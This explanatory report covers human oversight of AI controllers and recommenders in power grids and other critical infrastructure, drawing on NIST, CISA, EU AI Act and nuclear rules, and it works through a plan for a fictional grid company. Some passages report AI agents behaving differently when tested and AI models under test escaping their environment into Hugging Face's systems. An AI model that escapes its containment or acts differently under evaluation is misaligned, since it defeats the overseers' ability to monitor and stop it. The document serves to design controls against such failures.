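A grid company should examine the machine-learning controller before the recommender, because NIST gives the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death and warns that systems without direct human contact can still have downstream effects on safety. Another passage in the framework could be misread as supporting the opposite order. In it, NIST suggests that an AI system may call for lower initial priority if it interacts only with other computers and learned from non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment. The controller could seem to fit that description because it reads grid measurements and sends commands to breakers, whereas the recommender interacts with a person.

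### The concept note for critical infrastructure

NIST lets companies and sectors adapt the framework to their own setting in what it calls a profile. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated 7 April, announces a profile for critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk-management practices and communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers.

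The note lists eight examples of AI systems with features that could make them more trustworthy. It does not sort them by whether the AI advises or acts, and its descriptions are short, so some of the labels below are this report's judgements.

| Example | Safeguard | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plant monitoring | Protection against manipulated input; checks for conditions outside the verified range | Advises |
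| Diagnostic assistant | Traceable reasons for recommendations; an inventory of the AI's components | Advises |
| Compliance and risk monitoring | Transparency, explanations and a human in the loop | Advises |
| Predicting and maintaining system stability | Performance guarantees that engineers can verify | Advises when it predicts, acts when it maintains |
| Digital twin (a computer model of real equipment) for managing data centres in emergencies | Operation that avoids overloading fragile utilities | Could do either |
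| Optimisation | Graceful and visible loss of function; alerts to human supervisors | Probably acts |
| Cyber incident response by AI agents | Tested and verified guardrails | Acts |
| Robots and vehicles | Several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers | Acts |

The diagnostic assistant's safeguard gives a person a traceable reason for the diagnosis, which they can check. For instance, the assistant might report that a transformer's cooling is failing, and give as its reason that one sensor shows the temperature rising while the load is falling. The operator can then look at a second sensor. Without that reason, the operator could only accept the diagnosis or start from scratch. But the experiments described earlier found that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, so a traceable reason helps only if operators have time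 to follow it up. Auditors, who have more time, may benefit more.

Sheh and Stanley call this assistant deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Engineers can therefore reproduce a faulty diagnosis after an incident and find its cause. But a deterministic system can surprise its supervisor if it searches too many options for a person to follow, as the grid controller does.

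An explanation of a robot's decision would often come too late. An inspection robot in a substation might plan its route with AI while a separate, simple controller stops it whenever it comes within three metres of live equipment. The controller works without an explanation of the AI's route, and engineers can test its rule before the robot enters the substation. People do most of their oversight in advance, by setting the distance and checking that the sensors measure it correctly. They also need a way to retrieve a robot that has stopped in a bad place. A grid controller's fail-safe would have to relieve the overload as well as stop the controller.

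The optimiser's safeguard relies partly on the machine and partly on people. Graceful degradation means that a system loses some function without failing completely. If measurements from one region stopped arriving, a grid optimiser might stop switching there, continue elsewhere and alert the operator. The alert must leave the operator enough time to act. The operator in the time-budget example needed 10 minutes, so an alert 6 minutes before a line trips would be accurate but too late. The concept note calls for an alert but doesn't specify how early it must come.

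Of the eight safeguards, only the optimiser's alerts and the human in the loop for compliance monitoring mention people. Compliance monitoring is probably the least urgent task on the list. For robots and cyber defence, where seconds can matter, the note relies on technical safeguards. I think fast systems should put technical safeguards first, but the note leaves out what an operator should be able to do when a guardrail fails.

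Sheh and Stanley want the profile to address deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, and to take account of old equipment and limited resources. They do not list operators' workload, their practice or the time they need to take over. They do promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps". NIST has invited infrastructure companies to describe problems and gaps in existing guidance, so a company could ask NIST to include time budgets.

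No draft of the profile seems to have followed by early October 2026. NIST's *Concept Note*, the web page for the project, invites companies to join a mailing list and a group that will comment on the work. Meanwhile, a company can write its own profile. The framework suggests comparing a current profile, which records how the company manages a risk today, with a target profile, which records what it wants to achieve. Under Manage 2.4, the current profile might read "stop the controller within 12 minutes, with a manager's permission" and the target "stop it within one minute, on the operator's own authority".

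### When the AI defends the network

According to National Law Review, NIST also released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, NIST IR 8596, on 16 December 2025. NIST divides AI in cybersecurity into securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Automated response belongs to the second area. When NIST announced the draft, it did not specify which defensive actions an AI system may take without approval.

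A control room would need to settle that question before an attack. Suppose an AI tool suspects that an intruder has entered the network that carries commands to substations. If the tool only advises, an analyst may need 10 minutes to confirm the threat, and the intruder could open breakers in the meantime. If the tool acts, it can cut the connection within a second, but if the alarm is false, grid operators needlessly lose their measurements and remote control. A company could let the tool block a new outside connection by itself but require approval before it cuts the control room's own link. This would be one of the guardrails that the concept note calls for in cyber agents, and the company would have to test that the tool cannot get around it.

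NIST's Cyber AI Profile may eventually help companies decide which protections to put in place first. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes recommended priorities on a scale from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). The profile was still a draft in August 2026, when NIST published the *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026). Another report, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), lists use cases among the resources that could make the profile easier to use. A use case on a control-room network could address whether to disconnect quickly or wait for a human check.

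### Failures that outrun the responders

Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's account of the resulting report, NIST IR 8621. The workshop, held on 14 May 2026, drew more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. The warning is expert opinion and includes no response times, but the Knight Capital case supports it.

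ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that isolating a single machine may not end an AI agent's activity, because agents can reach several tools and connected services. Participants discussed revoking an agent's credentials and containing it according to what it has permission to do. This suggests that the stop command for a grid controller should withdraw its permission to operate breakers, since closing the program would not stop a second copy running on a backup server. A recommender without permission to operate breakers does not need this step.

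AI failures can also be hard to investigate, because a system may produce different outputs in similar conditions and engineers may be unable to reproduce the failure. Participants wanted better records of what agents do and the information they use. For a recommender, the record should include the list the operator saw and the action they chose. For a controller, the record should include the measurements, the alternatives the controller evaluated and each command it sent. Some of these records could contain sensitive information, so the company has to decide who may read them.

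NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, SP 800-61. One part of the update would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would matter most for the accidents described earlier, since nobody attacked FirstEnergy's alarm software or Knight's server. ExecutiveGov reports that in October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies issued voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or evaluation.

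The plans in IR 8621 have no deadlines. Participants also stressed that suppliers and their customers need clear responsibilities during an incident, and a grid company can set those out in a contract now. For example, if only the supplier can revoke the controller's credentials, the contract should state how quickly the supplier will do so outside working hours.

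## What regulators and security agencies ask of infrastructure operators

Grid companies can't be fined for ignoring the OECD's principles or NIST's framework, but some other rules on oversight are law. In the European Union, the AI Act will bind companies that supply or use certain AI systems. Power companies in North America must follow reliability standards that are not about AI but determine who may act in a control room. Cybersecurity agencies give the most detailed advice on AI in control systems, but following it is voluntary.

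### Advice on AI in control systems

The joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with seven partner agencies in December 2025 is addressed to owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It is voluntary, and it covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. It has four principles:

- Understand AI: learn how it fails, train staff, and check that the supplier built it securely.
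- Consider whether to use it: compare it with established technology, protect plant data, and find out what AI a supplier has put inside its products.
- Establish governance and assurance: decide who is responsible, and test the system away from live equipment first.
- Embed oversight and failsafes: keep people involved in critical decisions, monitor the AI, and prepare to run without it.

The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They cite safety and the risk that an AI system may be too slow for the strict timing of control equipment. Human approval would add to that delay, so a model that is too slow should not control such equipment at all.

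Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies suggest adding points at which a person steps in. A safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the equipment's state could trigger this intervention. For example, a grid company might let its controller regroup substations without approval while every line is below 90 per cent of its limit, and require approval once any line reaches that level. This limits the number of approvals, but operators must give them when they have the least time.

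The advice on failsafes is that a company should set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and that its incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. When buying a product, the company should negotiate the right to switch off AI features and ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. Suppliers should tell the company if they discover that the AI can give improper advice.

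False alarms worry the agencies because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a model checks 2,000 measurements every five minutes and wrongly flags one in 1,000. An operator would get 24 false alarms an hour and, at two minutes each, spend 48 minutes of every hour on them. If there is one real fault a day, fewer than one alarm in 500 is real. The agencies ask companies to compare false alarms with real ones in this way, but set no limit. In their invented example of a tool that predicts generator failures, they require data traffic to stay below 80 per cent of the network's capacity but require only that erroneous alarms be "rare".

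The agencies also warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, a concern that Bainbridge's work and some of the experiments support. They suggest training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or what they can see and hear. This is useful practice for someone who receives advice, but less useful for the operator of an automatic controller, who also has to practise doing the controller's job. The agencies do not suggest how often staff should practise.

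Their firmest warning is that language models, which can invent plausible but false answers, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. By safety they mean physical safety, such as keeping a dam or a treatment plant from harming people. The warning does not rule out a language model that advises while a person decides, but the same risk applies there, since an operator with only five minutes to act may follow an invented instruction. It would be safer to have the model find the right page of the official procedure and show it to the operator.

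### AI agents, and running without them

Six allied agencies from five countries followed this with joint advice on AI agents, mainly those built on language models (CISA, 2026). The advice, announced on 1 May, is also voluntary and is meant for developers, suppliers and operators in government, infrastructure and industry. It covers office computing and refers readers to the December guidance for control systems.

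The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. This affects the earlier proposal for a grid agent that alerts the operator when its own confidence is low. People could set the confidence threshold, but human review would still depend on the agent's estimate of its confidence. A rule based on the action itself, such as requiring approval for every line opening, does not depend on the agent's judgement.

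To write such rules, the agencies suggest sorting actions by their likely impact and by whether people can reverse them. On a grid, reversibility may depend on the time available. An operator can normally reverse a switching action, but if the equipment has a fifteen-minute waiting period and the line trips in ten minutes, the operator can't reverse it in time.

They recommend that an uncertain agent stop by default and refer the matter to a person. This is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, but the same fallback stranded Waymo's cars. It would be risky in a control room because stopping would not relieve an overloaded power line.

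The agencies also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and may behave differently when they are being tested. The danger became less hypothetical in July, when AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring and a way to interrupt agents, and noted that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. For a grid company, the lesson is to enforce the controller's limits in separate equipment, because the AI may not follow an instruction to stay within them.

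Through its CI Fortify initiative, which began on 5 May 2026, CISA asks companies to practise the skills that automation can erode, although the initiative is about surviving a cyberattack and not about AI. JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense writes in POWER that it assumes attackers in a conflict will already have some access to the control network, and that phone, internet and suppliers may be unavailable. CISA therefore advises operators to prepare to cut vital equipment off from other networks and keep the service running for weeks to months. In case isolation fails, it also recommends "practicing the replacement of systems or the transition to manual", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The guidance is advice, although Castellanos writes of what it "requires".

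If a company isolated its network, it would immediately lose access to any AI recommender or controller on a supplier's server, possibly for months. Suppose AI controllers let one operator cover three regions that would otherwise need one operator each. Running the regions by hand would add two positions. Staffing a position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people working 35 hours each, so the company would need about ten more trained people and would have to identify them before an attack.

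In July 2026 the agencies added a guide to isolation, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026). Advice on recovery was still being prepared in September, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. Matthew Rogers, a control systems expert at CISA, warned at the time that short tests of separate parts can mislead, and that a company must test the whole system to learn whether isolation works. A company that uses AI could switch it off during the isolation test and time how long operators take to relieve simulated overloads.

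### Attacks at machine speed

Human approval takes time, and attackers now leave defenders less time to respond. In its alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, CISA reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. Infrastructure companies were among the victims. CISA gives no number and does not report that any attack interrupted a physical service. The attackers use the same methods and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but they work faster and can go after more targets.

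Estimates of how fast attackers move depend on what is measured. The FBI found that some intrusions with one of these tools, ARTEX, went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. John Harmon, an executive at Elastic, told MeriTalk that defenders have to automate because attackers have, while people keep control of critical decisions. His company sells security software, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the timings support his case for automation. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system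 offline can still take an hour. With an hour-long decision and Elastic's eight-minute average, an attacker would have been using the stolen credentials for 52 minutes before anyone acted, even if the alert came at the moment of infection.

As a remedy, CISA asks organisations to name authorised users who can carry out containment actions that managers have already approved and engineers have tested. This removes most of the deciding step from the time budget, but the user still has to notice the attack and understand it well enough to pick the right action. Roth's remedy is to reduce what attackers can reach, for example by withdrawing services that nobody needs, which helps however slowly people decide.

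The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) goes further in its 27 May advice to large organisations. It sees a role for AI that runs several response plans at once at machine speed, but wants autonomous actions to be narrow, preapproved and reversible. It also wants a human to approve any action that has a high impact or changes the state of a system. These two rules overlap, because even blocking one suspicious connection changes the state of a firewall. The most workable reading is that people approve a small class of harmless, reversible blocks in advance and everything else individually. Futurescot reports that Britain's NCSC also envisages defensive agents that detect and contain breaches in real time, but describes them as a future development.

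These arguments apply to computer networks and only indirectly support automatic control of a power grid. A company can let software block an unknown login within a second and still require a person's approval before anything opens a breaker. Reversibility alone is a poor test of whether software should be allowed to cut the control room's link to its substations without approval, because losing measurements for two minutes may be harmless on a quiet night but disastrous during a storm.

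### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding law and, unlike most of the advice, divides duties between suppliers and users. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Aircraft and railway equipment mostly fall under separate EU laws.

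A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding on their own, give water-pressure monitoring as an example. They exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, so software that only defends a grid company's network would not count as high-risk on this ground.

A system may be classed as high-risk whether it advises or acts. The controller for the overloaded line is a strong candidate because its failure could damage equipment and cut off supply. The recommender may also qualify. Suppliers can claim an exemption for AI that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. But a ranked list of switching actions, which an operator may follow within minutes, probably influences the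 decision too much to be exempt.

The recitals also create a difficulty by describing safety components as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. A company could argue that a controller the grid depends on every five minutes is part of normal operation and therefore not a safety component. A court might well reject this argument because it would exempt the AI whose loss would harm society most, but the text does not rule it out.

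Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples use the case of the overloaded line.

| The overseer must be able to | If the AI advises | If the AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Know which overloads the list can miss | Notice a bad switching action without an alarm |
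| Stay aware of automation bias | Test the top option in the simulator | Keep checking after months without an error |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know what the ranking leaves out | Know why it opened a healthy line |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Ignore the list | Block the next action or undo the last one |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | Close the tool and search by hand | Stop it while something else relieves the line |

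The Act is one of the few laws that name automation bias, and it singles out systems that give recommendations. But awareness of the bias is weak protection against it. Training did not reduce omission errors in the cockpit experiments, so a paragraph in the supplier's manual is unlikely to reduce them.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The operator in the earlier example, who needed a manager's permission and got it after 12 minutes, arguably lacked that authority, even though the company had a written stop procedure.

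The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell workers before introducing it at their workplace. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people even when used as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and stop using the system until the problem is resolved. A company that cannot run its grid without the system would have to break this rule or risk a blackout, so in effect the rule requires grid operators to keep a fallback. Fines for breaching Articles 14 and 26 can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

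A company that builds its own controller is both supplier and deployer. In some cases, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought is also both. Connecting a recommender to the breakers could well count as a substantial modification, and the grid company would then have the supplier's duties under Article 14 as well as its own duties as deployer.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those used in infrastructure. A system already in service on that date generally becomes subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. A grid company that installs a controller in 2027 could run it for years outside these rules, though public authorities face a separate deadline.

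### When no person can react in time

In the earlier example of a sudden loss of generation, the grid began to disconnect customers after 3.2 seconds. If an AI system used batteries to stop the fall in frequency, nobody could judge its response before it took effect. On a strict reading of Article 14, such a system would be unlawful, because the overseer must be able to override its output "in any particular situation".

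The rest of the article, however, suggests that lawmakers did not intend to require a person to check every output of AI systems used in electricity supply. Oversight has to suit the risk, the degree of autonomy and the context, and suppliers may build some of the measures into the system. The article requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other features, but it sets no such requirement for electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen also read the Act as allowing fully automated operation, with built-in limits that the system cannot override.

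The more plausible reading is therefore that people must be able to oversee the system over the hours and weeks it is in use, even if they cannot judge each action. For the batteries, an engineer could limit how much power the AI may draw or release, an operator could review its responses after each disturbance, and either could switch it off between disturbances, leaving fixed-rule equipment to take over. The Act normally does not cover such equipment because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

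This reading reaches its limit if a single wrong response from the batteries could black out a region and nothing else would stop it. Reviewing the response the next morning would not be effective oversight, and a stop button would come too late to prevent the harm. The supplier would have to limit the harm one action could do to what the grid could survive, or leave the task to equipment whose behaviour engineers can verify. A system that acts at machine speed can meet Article 14 if people can tolerate the worst harm it can do before they can intervene. No court has ruled on the question, and the duties have not yet taken effect.

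### Aviation, grid and nuclear rules

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for companies that want approval for machine learning in aviation. The guidance divides AI applications into three levels, each with two parts. At level 1, the AI assists a person by supplying information (1A) or supporting a decision (1B). At level 2, a person and the AI work as a team. The AI may carry out what the person directs (2A), or decide and act itself while the person supervises and shares authority (2B). At level 3, the AI decides and acts largely alone, and the person can (3A) or cannot (3B) override it.

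The recommender for the overloaded line would be level 1B, and the controller would be 2B if the operator is actually watching it. EASA's detailed 2024 guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, so aviation has no worked-out way to approve unsupervised AI, even though the classification includes it. Because the levels describe authority and barely account for time, a system that gives a pilot ten seconds to object and one that gives half a second could both be graded 2B.

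Aviation also has binding rules on whom to obey when instructions conflict, which the Tupolev crew at Überlingen needed. EU law now requires pilots to follow a collision-avoidance instruction from TCAS at once, even if it contradicts the air traffic controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. TCAS doesn't use machine learning. A grid company could write a similar rule for its recommender only if it had comparable evidence that the tool is right in such conflicts.

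NERC's reliability standards for North American power grids have been mandatory since 2007. They apply to the companies that run the grid, and their definitions assume human operators. They define a system operator as an individual in a control centre and an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel. Other companies must obey such an instruction unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. On that wording, only a certified operator, not an AI, could order a neighbouring company to cut generation. But the standards do not forbid a company from letting software switch its own lines.

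One standard requires companies that run transmission grids to have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software stops, as it did in Ohio at the start of the 2003 blackout. The rule covers alarm systems, so companies can choose whether to add the same safeguard to software that recommends actions.

Nuclear regulators have been the most cautious. Long-standing US rules allow only licensed operators to handle the controls that change a reactor's power, and require one to be present at the controls during operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been overhauling its rules since a May 2025 presidential order, so companies need to check the current text. The NRC's 2023 AI plan, which does not bind companies, sketches four levels of autonomy, from a machine that gives insight to one that decides with no human intervention. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators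 jointly advised developers to consider how much autonomy the AI has together with what would happen if it failed. The OECD's framework also covers both.

Britain's nuclear regulator comes closest to setting a time budget. Under its principles for inspectors, which are guidance and not law, safety systems should start automatically, without anyone having to act, for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. NERC's standards for the American grid use the same number in nearly the opposite way, giving companies at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back within its most critical limits. The nuclear approach protects operators from having to think too fast, but it depends on simple, well-tested automatic responses, which engineers don't have for many overloaded power lines.

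### Four modes for eleven sectors

Sharma and Pursiainen propose one scheme for all of infrastructure. They start from the 11 sectors in an EU directive on critical services and assign their four arrangements, from out of the loop to human in command, to most of them. The assignments concern robots and vehicles, which mostly inspect equipment:

| Sector | Routine work | Serious or unusual decisions |
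|---|---|---|
| Energy | On or in the loop | Human in command during large outages |
| Transport | On the loop | In the loop, or human in command |
| Water and digital networks | On the loop | In the loop if safety or service is at stake |
| Hospitals | In the loop | Human in command |
| Farming | On the loop | In the loop if safety, the environment or supply is at stake |
| Space | Out of or on the loop | Human in command for the mission's strategy |

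The scheme fits some of the rules well. It leaves the decision to restore service after an outage to people, as North American practice does, and installations are expected to combine or switch modes as their tasks change. But sectors are too broad a basis for regulation. A drone that photographs pylons and a controller that disconnects power lines both belong to the energy sector, though the drone can fail without cutting anyone's power.

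The transport row conflicts with the evidence on time because it switches from supervision to prior approval in emergencies, when a person has the least time to approve anything. An autonomous car that has to wait for permission to avoid a pedestrian will hit them. British nuclear inspectors would instead expect an automatic response first and a person's decision once the plant is stable. The proposal works better if "emergency" means the hours after an accident, when someone has to choose which road to close or which train to send back.

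Sharma and Pursiainen draw on international technical standards to argue that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. But they also leave millisecond load balancing to AI, where nobody could take control in time. They resolve most of this conflict by requiring that safety in such cases come from the design and its safeguards. This is in effect the same answer as for Article 14, and NIST's concept note relies on similar safeguards for fast systems. The boundary between the modes would then depend on how long a person has to take control and how much harm the system can do in that time, but the scheme includes neither measurement.

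## An oversight plan for one control room, worked through

Norvale Grid is a fictional company that runs a transmission grid from one control room. It has bought the recommender for overloaded lines and may later let the same software switch equipment by itself. All figures about Norvale, including the pass marks for its tests, are invented, and a real company would have to work out its own. Norvale's operators need the same 10 minutes as in the earlier time-budget example, including 2 minutes to carry out the remedy.

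### Filling in a template

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight. A company first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. It then describes the oversight task, the technology that supports it, the people who do it and the rules they follow. Finally, it sets out how these people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. It fills in the oversight parts separately for the real-time, systemic and compliance layers.

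In the template's air-traffic example, controllers can accept an AI recommendation, modify it, override it, check it with a pilot or supervisor, or temporarily disable one AI function. Engineers and experienced controllers look for patterns in the logs, and compliance officers can suspend a system. The example also lists ways oversight could fail, such as heavy workload or confusion about whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible.

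Norvale names one operator on each shift as the tool's overseer, because the template's hiring example showed that responsibility could become diffuse between two overseers. An engineer and a senior operator review the tool's performance every week. A compliance officer from outside the operations department can suspend the tool.

The template asks how often people monitor and intervene, but has no entry for how long they have. Norvale adds one.

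### Sorting the actions

The time budgets come from PJM (2026), a transmission manual for a large part of the eastern United States. PJM's operators have 15 minutes to correct a line that is above its normal rating or its long-term emergency rating, and in the second case they may also disconnect customers. Above the load-dump rating, which is higher still, they have 5 minutes. If a simulation shows that a line would become overloaded only after another failure, they have 30 minutes.

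Norvale's operators can meet the 15-minute and 30-minute limits but not the 5-minute one. Engineering studies might give them more time. PJM allows 30 minutes instead of 15 for some overloads if the line has an approved 30-minute rating.

BCS, the British professional body for computing, recommends in its advice on automating cyber defence in infrastructure that a system be divided into tasks and that how far to automate each be judged separately. Norvale does this for the tool's possible actions. While the tool advises, an operator carries out all of them.

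| Action | Time to carry out | Can someone undo it in time? | What the tool may do once it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a battery's output | Under 1 minute | Yes, while the battery has charge or room to spare | Act at once |
| Regroup a substation | 2 minutes | No, the equipment has a 15-minute waiting period | Act after a countdown, or at once above the load-dump rating |
| Open a line | 2 minutes | No, for the same reason | Act only after approval |
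| Change a power station's output | 10 minutes | Only slowly | Recommend |
| Disconnect customers | 1 minute | Supply can return, but some harm is permanent | Recommend |

When there are 15 minutes, the tool announces a regrouping immediately but waits until minute 8 to carry it out. By then, an operator working at the usual pace has chosen a remedy and can veto the tool's. If the operator is slow or busy elsewhere, the tool acts and finishes by minute 10, which leaves 5 minutes for a second remedy if the first fails. The F-16's collision-avoidance system works similarly but leaves no time for a second attempt.

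Above the load-dump rating, waiting for a veto would use up too much of the 5 minutes. While the tool only advises, operators follow a card with a prepared remedy for the overloaded line. They practise until they can notice the overload and apply the remedy in 3 minutes, as Bainbridge recommended for emergencies that leave little time to think.

### Limits outside the AI model

Norvale installs a gate between the tool and the breakers, a small program with fixed rules and no machine learning. Every command from the tool has to pass through it. After the OpenAI incident described earlier, Norvale does not rely on instructions to the AI.

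While the tool advises, the gate blocks all its commands. Once the tool acts, the gate applies these rules:

- It passes only battery changes and substation arrangements that engineers have already approved, as Australian advice on autonomous cyber defence recommends. Opening a line also needs an operator's confirmation.
- It tests each action in Norvale's existing simulator and blocks any that would overload a line if one more element failed.
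- It allows at most two regroupings in 15 minutes, because Knight Capital's server did most of its damage by repeating an error.
- It blocks everything if measurements are more than a minute old or the readings from the two ends of a line disagree. A single false sensor reading was enough to set off the software in the 737 MAX.

The gate itself could fail or come under attack. Gaube and colleagues warn that attackers may target the oversight arrangements as well as the AI. Norvale therefore requires two engineers to approve any change to the rules, and the gate blocks all commands if it loses power.

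### What the screen has to show

Software built to act can also advise operators. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes how to use an agent trained for fully autonomous grid control as an assistant. The agent suggests single actions or sequences of actions, and the operator confirms the best one. The recommender in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* also takes into account whether the grid would stay secure after a further failure.

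Norvale's advice screen shows three options with the evidence for and against each, as GridOptions does. For each option, it gives the expected line loading, the effect of one more failure and the latest time the operator can choose it. Operators can also enter their own remedy and compare it with the three options. The screen shows when the tool last finished a calculation, because FirstEnergy's operators could not tell whether a lack of alarms meant that the grid was healthy or that the alarm system had failed.

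When there is one overload and at least 15 minutes to respond, the options appear after a one-minute delay. This gives the operator time to look at the grid first, since experiments found that people relied less on AI when they had to think before seeing its advice. When there are several overloads, the options appear immediately.

An operator who supervises the tool needs different information. The screen shows the tool's last action, its next action, the reason for the next action and the countdown. It also shows which equipment is in a waiting period, so the operator knows which remedies remain. If the operator expects a storm to hit a certain line, they can press one button to keep the tool from acting on that line's substations.

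Norvale also helps the operator notice errors the tool does not report. One minute after each action, the gate compares the measured loading with the tool's prediction and sounds an alarm if they differ by more than five percentage points. The ordinary overload alarms run on a separate system, so they still work if the tool fails. Norvale puts all of this on the operators' existing displays instead of adding another screen, following the advice in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

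### Stopping the tool and doing without it

Any operator on duty may stop the tool without asking a manager, because in the earlier example a 12-minute wait for permission let the line trip. One button vetoes the tool's next action. Another blocks all its commands but lets it keep advising. A third blocks its commands and also removes its advice from the screen, in case its measurements are wrong. Only the shift supervisor and an engineer together can restore the tool's permission to act.

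PJM already has a similar arrangement for line ratings that change with the weather. Its software checks each new set of ratings and normally accepts it, but an operator can switch to a manual mode in which every set needs human approval. If the ratings stop arriving, the line's owner has 5 minutes to report this and propose interim ratings. PJM's manual does not describe this software as AI, but the arrangement shows that a control room can switch quickly between automatic acceptance and human approval.

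After stopping the tool, operators search for remedies themselves, using the prepared cards if time is short. The next fallback is a fixed-rule scheme that reduces generation on the overloaded side of the grid. A fallback can cost more than the AI's remedies, provided it brings every line back within its limit. According to Gaube and colleagues, many air-traffic organisations take the same approach, with backup systems that do just enough for all aircraft to land safely.

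If the tool has let Norvale run its lines closer to their limits, the company must also reduce the flows when the tool is off. Otherwise operators will face more overloads than they did before Norvale bought it.

### Staff for the busiest hour

In the worst hour of a winter storm, Norvale expects 12 overloads and 30 minutes of other urgent work. It plans for operators to be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, because queueing theory predicts that waits grow steeply as operators approach full workload.

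| Situation | Work in the hour | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool advises, and each overload takes 6 minutes | 12 × 6 + 30 = 102 minutes | 3 (57% busy) |
| The tool acts on 9 overloads, which take 2 minutes each to check, and leaves 3 that take 10 minutes each | 9 × 2 + 3 × 10 + 30 = 78 minutes | 2 (65% busy) |
| The tool is off, and each overload takes 10 minutes | 12 × 10 + 30 = 150 minutes | 4 (63% busy) |

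Norvale keeps three operators on duty whether the tool advises or acts, and brings in a fourth before a forecast storm. If Norvale cut one position because the tool can act, and the tool then failed during the storm, the two remaining operators would have 150 minutes of work to do in an hour, but only 120 minutes between them. Extra staff could not arrive before the first line tripped. At about five people for each position, the three positions need 15 operators.

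In quiet hours, boredom is the greater danger. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU allows airport staff to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes during that time. Watching a grid requires less constant searching than inspecting X-rays, and the new person needs time to catch up after each handover. Norvale changes the person watching the acting tool every 30 minutes, which matches Bainbridge's limit.

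### Four tests and their pass marks

| Test | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tool unseen beside operators | Serious errors and missed overloads in 300 real cases | No serious errors, at most 6 missed overloads |
| Planting wrong advice in training | Planted errors caught, and sound advice rejected | At least 80% caught, at most 5% rejected |
| Surprise takeover drills | Time from the tool's failure until the line is back within its limit | Within 15 minutes in at least 57 of 60 drills |
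| Shifts without the tool | Median time to relieve an overload by hand | At most 1 minute longer than before Norvale installed the tool |

In the unseen trial, the tool receives live measurements, but its output goes only to a log. Operators work as usual and don't see the output, so it can't mislead them. Engineers then replay each case in the simulator to see what the tool's first choice would have done. A serious error is a choice that would have overloaded another line. CISA recommends testing on dedicated equipment and then on realistic systems before production, so the unseen trial comes after both tests. Norvale runs the trial once before the tool may advise and again before it may act, the second time also recording when the tool would have switched.

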